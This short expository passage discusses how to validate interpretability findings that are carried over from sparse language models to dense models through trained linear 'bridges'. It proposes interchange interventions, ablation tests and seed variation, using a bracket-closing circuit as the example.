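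Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges". These are linear maps that convert the activity of one model into that of the other at successive layers. Training required good text prediction on every route through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. The bridges act as a series of stitches, so good performance does not by itself show that the two models compute the same things. This problem is probably worse in the digit experiments, because predicting text requires many more distinctions than sorting images into ten classes. A joining layer that only relabels a few clusters would not be enough for good text prediction.

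Before applying a finding about a sparse model to its dense partner, researchers should test it with an interchange intervention through the bridge. Suppose a sparse circuit seems to record whether a bracket in the text is still open. The researchers would change that variable in the sparse model, carry the change across to the dense model, and check whether the dense model becomes more or less likely to close a bracket, as expected from the circuit. They would have to finalise the bridge before the test, because a bridge fitted to make the intervention succeed might produce the expected effect by itself. A bridge fitted in the same way to an untrained dense model should fail the test.

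The researchers would also need to remove the corresponding activity from the dense model. If the model still closed brackets correctly, it would have another way of doing so, and the sparse circuit would explain at most part of how the model closes them. Repeating the test with sparse models trained from different random weights would show whether the explanation depends on which sparse model the researchers trained.
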